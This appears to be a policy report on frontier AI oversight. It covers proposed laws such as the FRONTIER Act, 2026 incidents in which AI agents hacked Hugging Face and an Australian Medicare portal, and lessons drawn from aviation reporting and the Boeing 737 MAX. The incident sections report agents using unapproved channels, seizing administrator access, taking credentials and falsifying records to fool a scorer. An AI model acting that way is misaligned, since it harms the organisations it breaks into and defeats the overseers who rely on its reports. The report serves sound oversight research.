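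Embedded evaluators could learn much more than an official who reads a quarterly summary. They could notice a problem before a release, even if nobody had thought to ask about it. But the companies made these promises voluntarily and could presumably withdraw them. Under SB 53, California could fine a developer for breaking its pledge if the developer had written that pledge into its published framework.

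### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports and write the detailed rules.

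The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of such incidents is broader than SB 53's and includes any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The time limit would start once the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, so the developer could not wait to finish an investigation before reporting.

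The bill also provides for two kinds of outside check. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. The verifier could see unredacted records and interview staff, and its work would cover internal deployment. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the company at the same time, and the company could not edit the findings beforehand.

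The standard the verifier would apply is less reassuring. The bill requires enough protection to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A developer that expects its model to cure several diseases could use this standard to defend a worrying chance of disaster. The verifier would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risks, with little past experience to base either estimate on.

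The bill's wording leaves some doubt about how much of the yearly audit reports the government would see. Under the audit clause, officials would receive a redacted copy of the auditor's report and could request access to a redacted version. A separate clause requires a company that redacts a publication to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. This clause would probably cover the audit report, but lawmakers could easily clarify the wording.

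The FRONTIER Act would set fines of up to $1 million per violation, as in California, but would count each day as a new violation. A single $1 million fine would not deter the company in the earlier example, which gained $20 million by skipping a safety step, even if the state was certain to catch it. If the violation lasted a year, the Act's maximum fine would be $365 million, and the company could expect to lose money by skipping the step if the chance of a full fine was above about 5.5%.

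The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model, including one in internal use, that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives limits of 45 days for a provisional order and 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary could renew after a new finding. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

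Anthropic has pitched a weaker draft bill to members of Congress, which Politico revealed in October. It would also have independent evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to CNA. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

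A narrower option, Republican Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to report dangerous incidents and capabilities to the Commerce Department. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the reportable events include evidence that a model can, on its own, speed up the development of more powerful AI, which would be useful to know even if nothing had gone wrong.

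### Cost, secrecy and state law

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. METR's $71 million in funding commitments is roughly 0.7% of the $10 billion in spending that would put a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. A developer that barely qualified for the lower tier would find the expense harder to bear, since it might have only $50 million in revenue over three years.

A harder problem is whether anyone can do the work well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its evaluations and audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, though its drafters partly anticipated it. Verifiers would have to propose their methods to get a licence, and could lose it if the technology made those methods obsolete.

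The government would need people who could judge those proposals. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions. The office would have 180 days to write rules on frameworks, licensing and conflicts of interest. Once the first suitable verifier got its licence, very large developers would have up to a year to hire one. Even if the office met its deadline, the first assessment might not begin until about 18 months after the bill became law.

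Secrecy is a more serious concern, since hackers can target auditors too. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to work on the developer's premises. These precautions are sensible, but they would make it harder for an auditor to support a critical finding later. For verifiers, the bill requires such restrictions to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and any serious limit on access would have to appear in the report.

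The biggest political fight is over preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting, including, according to Trahan's office, the California, New York and Illinois laws. Supporters say one national rule is easier to follow than fifty state rules. Erin Houchin, a Republican who backed an earlier draft, argued that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete while doing little for consumers.

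That earlier draft would have overridden a wider range of state laws on AI development, and the AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen criticized it, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the newer bill still preempts state laws and has no channel for whistleblowers. If the bill overrode SB 53 on the day it passed, California could lose its incident reports up to six months before the federal government had a system to receive them.

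Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

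## When governments learned of the 2026 intrusions by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered computer systems without permission, mostly while their developers were training or testing them. These intrusions show how long a government can remain unaware of a serious failure at an AI company. Sometimes the company did not know what its agents had done, and sometimes it knew but told no one.

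| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | OpenAI, by email. The prime minister told the public on 24 September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after earlier warnings | 20 July | The victim, on 16 July. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July |
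| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | Anthropic, on 30 July |
| Google: several systems | May | Unclear | Unclear | The press. Google confirmed it in September |

There is no documented sign that an employee tipped anyone off in any of the four cases.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where AI developers share models, data and code. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its staff detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

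OpenAI learned that the attacker was its own software only after a separate alert on 19 July. Its security staff investigated, compared evidence with Hugging Face on 20 July and realised that the two companies were probably looking at the same attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI was quick to disclose what had happened once it understood it. But according to its technical report of 26 August, it had been missing warnings for weeks. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July a second alert led them to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI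 took that system offline, added protections and warned the company that makes the software. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". Agents taking over an internal system is a conspicuous sign, even though hindsight makes alerts look clearer than they were and a company that tests hacking agents must see a lot of odd activity. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered. At least one team had seen some of this in May, but the people who needed the information did not have it.

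### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. The visit was planned for two days. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days on its premises in total.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been in contact, and that about 700 of them had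 joined the attack.

The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly either, so they had to ask for data and rely on what the company sent. It sent far more than three people could read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them.

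OpenAI also limited the scope of METR's investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as only 7 to 13 July, the dates of nearly all the transcripts. The terms excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's own investigation. METR therefore had no mandate to find out who had seen the June and July alerts, or why managers let the tests restart. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked some of OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist the company's lawyers. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of who knew what and when.

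OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. It also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some judgement calls during editing. A government inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because the inspector would not need an invitation.

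METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

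### The Australian Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed older training and test runs to look for other victims. On 28 July it reported that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which models had used other people's accounts. In mid-August it found activity on the websites of four Australian public bodies.

The worst case was at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer in public data and, on 18 June, got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics site. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), Australian officials said the site holds only aggregate figures and is separate from the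 systems that handle claims. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached any patient's records. The other three cases were milder, and at one agency the model's attempts to get past access controls failed.

Services Australia first heard from OpenAI on 10 September, which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said was 84 days after the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. These show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI therefore seems not to have known what its model had done for up to 55 of the 84 days, but it knew for at least the last 29 and did not tell Australia.

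When OpenAI did write, it emailed a public inbox for tips about security flaws, which was checked once a day. Staff read the email on the afternoon of 11 September. By 15 September they had confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and taken the site offline. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, and Albanese told the public on 24 September.

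The government therefore caused some of the delay, and governments may have their own reasons not to tell the public about an incident. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September called the breach "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications. Her staff had seen news reports that OpenAI was publishing other incidents, and worried that the company might reveal this one before they were ready. That day the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent.

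OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But the email it eventually sent got an important fact wrong. It said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, the passwords and keys used to get into a system. The minister's briefing repeated this. OpenAI's later public statement, reproduced at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among what the model retrieved. An email in August might have contained more mistakes, but it would have let Services Australia close the security hole about four weeks sooner and start checking its own logs.

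OpenAI also had a chance to raise the matter in person. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Altman may not have been told about it.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six incident reports. The Australian breach does not seem to have been among them. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that incidents affecting a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track". Delaying publication is sensible, because publishing the details of a security hole before its owner has fixed it would help other attackers, but this is no reason to delay telling the owner.

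### What OpenAI told the Australian parliament

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to come. Kwon apologised and said the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he explained the choice of inbox by saying staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He said OpenAI would now notify people even when it had only partial information.

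Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This was probably the most important thing the committee heard. The government's own monitoring had missed the intrusion for almost three months, and the victim couldn't report it because it hadn't noticed. From 12 August to 10 September, the only people likely to tell Australia about it worked at OpenAI. The company could perhaps have kept quiet for good, and it deserves some credit for not doing so.

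By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, far more than the small number of cases it had described in July. The count doesn't show how serious the incidents were. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review and using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data. The review went back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

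No government could do that search itself, so how much a government learns depends on how thoroughly each company searches. This makes companies difficult to compare. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. That is reassuring if the search was good, but a company that searched badly could also truthfully report finding no such access.

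Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unapproved internet use. He credited this monitoring with helping the company report a more recent incident to the state government of New South Wales within 48 hours. Better monitoring can help a company discover an incident sooner, but the company can still choose to delay reporting it.

### Anthropic and Google

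Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company found the intrusions by searching its own records. In the earliest case, the announcement came more than two months, and perhaps almost four, after the intrusion. It isn't clear how much of that time passed before Anthropic discovered the intrusion, so nobody can judge whether the company disclosed it promptly.

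Google's model Gemini got into multiple systems in May, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports. Google confirmed this in September after a press report. Journalists can learn of a breach from a victim or a security researcher as easily as from staff, so that press report is not evidence of a whistleblower at Google.

### Did anyone have to report?

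OpenAI's notice to Australia seems to have been voluntary. The Australian government was still considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, and Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been trying to develop a standard for its voluntary actions. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a legal duty to report. Australia already had laws against computer intrusion, and the government asked a taskforce to look at whether anyone had committed an offence.

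California's SB 53 probably did not cover the Medicare breach, because nobody died or was injured. The Hugging Face attack is less clear, because the law can cover deception even when nobody is hurt. METR found that agents in that attack had studied how to falsify their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. The test was meant to measure hacking, so the law's exemption for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply. But the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automated scorer, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this was cheating on a test, not an attempt to escape control.

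In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic filed incident reports, though lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such cases. New York's law was not yet in force. If the FRONTIER Act had been law, its 72-hour limit would probably have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by about 15 August. The report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and Australia would have depended on Washington to pass it on.

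Two American inquiries may fill some of the gaps. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation began before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so the admission can't have prompted it. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, so it could demand the internal messages about the June and July alerts, which METR had no mandate to investigate.

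## Aviation's crew reports and the Boeing 737 MAX

Since 1976, American pilots who make a dangerous mistake have been able to report it to NASA, which removes their names and warns others about the hazard. Boeing's engineers and factory managers had no comparable system when they noticed problems with the 737 MAX, and they mostly told other people at Boeing. Two of the planes then crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. Insiders did not prevent either crash, but they later gave investigators a great deal of information.

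### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was heading for Dulles airport, near Washington, in bad weather. A controller cleared it to approach the runway while it was still more than 40 miles away. The approach chart gave a minimum altitude of 1,800 feet for the last part of the route, and the crew took the clearance to mean they could descend to that height immediately. The controller assumed the pilots would stay above the high ground on the way. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

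About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported the incident to United's internal safety programme. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, split three to two over the cause. The majority blamed the crew's decision to descend, but attributed it to unclear air traffic control procedures. The minority put more of the blame on the controllers. Experienced people still disagreed about what the clearance meant after months of investigation, so a report from a crew that had misread it and survived would have been very useful.

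Pilots had a good reason not to send such reports to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. In 1975 the agency promised limited immunity to those who reported their mistakes, but many distrusted a programme run by the same body that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports, because it understood aviation and had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

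### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The Aviation Safety Reporting System lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report safety problems confidentially. A neutral body collects the reports, removes names and limits the penalties for those who file them.

The process starts when someone sends NASA a form, online or by post. Analysts with experience in aviation read it, usually within a few days. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or someone else who can deal with it, such as an airport or manufacturer. NASA can't order anyone to fix the problem.

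The analysts may also phone the person for more detail, which they could not do if reports were anonymous. They then return the part of the form with the person's name, stamped as proof of filing. NASA removes other identifying details before adding the report to a public database, where airlines and researchers can search for similar events. It also publishes a monthly newsletter based on the reports.

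Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, flies 500 feet too low, and reports the mistake to NASA within ten days. If the FAA later learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or conduct that shows a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

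In recent years NASA has received roughly 100,000 reports a year, and about two million since 1976. These numbers are evidence that people trust the system, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous flying is. Many pilots file mainly to protect their licence, and NASA warns against using the count to estimate how often a problem occurs.

It is also hard to say how many crashes the system has prevented. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) cites an FAA estimate that deaths per passenger in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. Crew reports probably contributed, but so did better equipment and training.

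The system works partly because most reports cost the reporter's employer very little. A pilot can describe a confusing chart without the airline losing a sale. But crews tend to report what they have seen themselves, so they would struggle to report a flaw in software nobody has told them about.

### Boeing staff who work for the FAA

An aircraft maker has to show the FAA that a new design meets the agency's safety rules, which can involve thousands of separate checks. The FAA does not have enough engineers to do them all, so under delegated certification the manufacturer's own staff carry out many of the approvals on its behalf. At Boeing, these staff are called authorised representatives.

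There is a decent case for letting Boeing's employees do some of the FAA's work. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any official could, and the FAA has delegated some of its work for about a century. But Boeing pays the employees authorised to represent the FAA, and some have two conflicting jobs. Richard Kucera, a former engineer at GE Aviation, told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test engines for the FAA while preparing the same engines to pass.

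The FAA used to supervise designated engineers individually. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, it now delegates authority to the company as a whole and mostly oversees the company's systems. By early 2021, the FAA office responsible for Boeing had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing engineers acting for the agency, or about 60 for each official.

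In theory, delegated certification reduces the information gap between a company and its regulator, because the regulator has representatives inside the company. This works only if those representatives tell the regulator what they learn.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX updated an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous version's and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

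A sensor on each side of the aircraft measures its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the wings lose lift. When MCAS received a high reading, it pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS used only one of the two sensors. If that sensor was faulty, MCAS could push the nose down when the angle was normal, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

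Boeing originally intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, when it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds to meet FAA requirements on how the aircraft behaved close to a stall. At low speeds it could move the stabiliser by up to about 2.5 degrees, roughly four times as far. MCAS could now also act soon after take-off, when a crew has little height in which to recover.

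Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, approved the change. He told the committee's staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

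### What Boeing told the FAA

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing had reasons to make it sound unimportant. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

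In June 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it a new function could have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that this person told the FAA.

Hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud in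 2022.

Boeing was only partly to blame for the information the FAA lacked. The FAA offices that worked on the MAX communicated badly with one another, and the agency did not question Boeing's answers closely enough. Boeing also had no legal duty to share some of the most important evidence. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

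### Warnings before the crashes

Several employees noticed dangers while Boeing was developing and building the MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced what happened to their concerns.

| When | Concern | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | An engineer proposed synthetic airspeed, a computed speed that pilots could compare with the measured one | Managers rejected it because of cost and the likely need for simulator training |
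| December 2015 | An authorised representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS | Inside Boeing. The aircraft entered service with MCAS using one sensor |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an authorised representative worried about MCAS working against the pilot and about faulty sensor readings | Colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the concerns |
| June 2016 | Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue | A colleague replied that he did not think so |
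| June 2018 | A factory manager, Ed Pierson, warned that tired and rushed workers might be building defects into aircraft | The head of the 737 programme, and later Boeing's lawyers and board |

The questions from 2015 and 2016 came close to describing the crashes. In both accidents, one faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly while the pilots struggled against it. The colleague who dismissed the second question in June 2016 acknowledged that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the aircraft badly out of trim.

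These warnings look clearer now than they did then, because engineers ask many questions while developing an aircraft and most do not concern a fatal flaw. Boeing's answer to this question was that pilots could turn off the electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches. This depended on the pilots recognising the problem quickly, and Boeing's own simulator test had cast doubt on whether they would.

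The representatives may not have broken any rule by keeping quiet. The committee acknowledged that some of the failures it documented violated neither FAA regulations nor guidance. The representatives could reasonably have thought that raising the problem with colleagues was all their job required. A law that protects only reports of illegal acts would have been little help to them, since Boeing and the FAA both maintained, even after the crashes, that the certification had been compliant.

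Boeing's handling of a faulty warning message shows how accommodating authorised representatives could be. The message was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that it did not work on most of the fleet. An authorised representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing told neither its customers nor the FAA about the fault until after the first crash, more than 14 months after discovering it. By then it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. FAA rules did not require such a message, but once it was part of the approved design, Boeing had to supply one that worked.

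### Boeing's survey of its authorised representatives

Boeing had evidence that some authorised representatives felt unable to act independently. In November 2016 it surveyed more than 520 staff who did delegated work. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which reported that 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure. Of those, 80% had experienced it more than once. Some blamed heavy workloads and tight schedules, and others blamed the confusion of having two roles.

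The survey also found that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasised to the committee that 97% understood how to report it. People may know how to report pressure and still expect to suffer for doing so.

"Undue pressure" is subjective, and the survey can't show how often pressure changed a safety decision. People who had experienced it may also have been more likely to respond. But Boeing collected these answers itself, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, so its leaders had reason to suspect a problem without an outside investigation.

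### Ed Pierson and the factory

The best-documented warning was about how Boeing built the aircraft. Ed Pierson, a retired naval officer, was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. In 2018 the company was increasing production from 47 aircraft a month to 52. Parts were arriving late, 38 unfinished aircraft stood outside the factory, and employees were working weekend after weekend.

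On 9 June 2018, Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme. He wrote that exhausted employees were bypassing established procedures and that he now hesitated to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. He recommended stopping the production line until workers could catch up. Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule and that the company was trying to give people time off.

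Pierson waited more than five weeks for a meeting with Campbell, where he said that the armed forces would halt an operation that showed similar signs of danger. By Pierson's account, Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing did not slow production, and Pierson retired early in August. By September, the factory had fallen further behind, and Boeing had rehired about 600 retired employees.

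Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October, killing all 189 people on board. Pierson then tried to reach Boeing's lead investigator and, when that failed, wrote to Muilenburg in December. A company lawyer spoke to Pierson in January. On 19 February 2019, he wrote to every member of the board and asked them to pass his concerns to the FAA, the NTSB and the Indonesian authorities. He had received no reply from the board when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March, killing 157 people.

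Pierson approached federal agencies himself only after the second crash. He and his lawyers sent three letters to the head of the FAA, three to the NTSB and one to the Secretary of Transportation. The FAA took five months to arrange an interview, and did so after members of Congress publicly pressed it at a hearing in December 2019. Pierson gave the agency a list of employees to question. In late August 2020, about six months after the interview, the man at the top of the list told Pierson that the FAA still had not contacted him.

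Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing had looked into Pierson's concerns and added some quality checks, but he confirmed that it had not changed the production rate at the time. Pierson said the company never reported any findings to him.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either MAX crash, although some accounts say he predicted the crashes. He had no role in designing the aircraft and did not know about the flaws in MCAS. Stopping the production line might have delayed the two aircraft that crashed, but every other MAX had the same software. His experience shows more about how Boeing and the FAA handled a serious warning than about what a faster response would have achieved.

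### Between the two crashes

The Lion Air crash had an uncomfortable similarity to TWA 514. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft, and the same faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had saved the aircraft.

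After the first crash, some American pilots sent reports about the MAX to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. At least two said that soon after they engaged the autopilot, the nose dropped unexpectedly. MCAS does not operate with the autopilot on, so these events probably had another cause. Another captain rightly complained that the manual explained the aircraft's systems very poorly. The reports attracted public attention only after the second crash, when journalists searched the database. The FAA has since arranged for its head to receive regular summaries of pilots' complaints from the system.

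The FAA had better evidence than a few pilots' reports. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX could have another 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The same month, Boeing told the agency it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

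Airliner fleets fly for decades, so 15 crashes might mean one every two or three years on average. Officials may have thought the risk was tolerable for the few months a repair would take. It was still an extraordinary risk for a modern airliner, and the second crash came about three months later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. An earlier tip from an engineer could have helped the FAA before it certified the aircraft, but by December 2018 the agency's main failure was how it used the information it had.

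### What insiders gave the investigators

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained about 600,000 pages of records, held two dozen official interviews and opened a hotline for whistleblowers. Most of the evidence about MCAS came from Boeing's own emails and documents, which Congress could demand once people had died. Whistleblowers provided material that investigators might not have known to request, such as the survey of authorised representatives.

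In October 2019, the press reported that a Boeing engineer had filed an internal complaint about the rejection of synthetic airspeed. In 2020 he wrote to the Senate that a manager had told him in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." The quote is one person's recollection of a private conversation, but a 2014 document confirms that Boeing staff had recommended synthetic airspeed for the 737, partly because the aircraft could not replace false readings on a display with correct ones.

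Democratic staff wrote both of the main congressional reports. Republicans on the House committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The language is harsh in places, but the most damaging findings rest on Boeing's own records.

Seven whistleblowers let the Senate Commerce Committee name them in its report, and five of them, including Pierson, influenced the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Maria Cantwell, the committee's chair, credited them with "invaluable insight" in *Commerce Committee Releases Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021).

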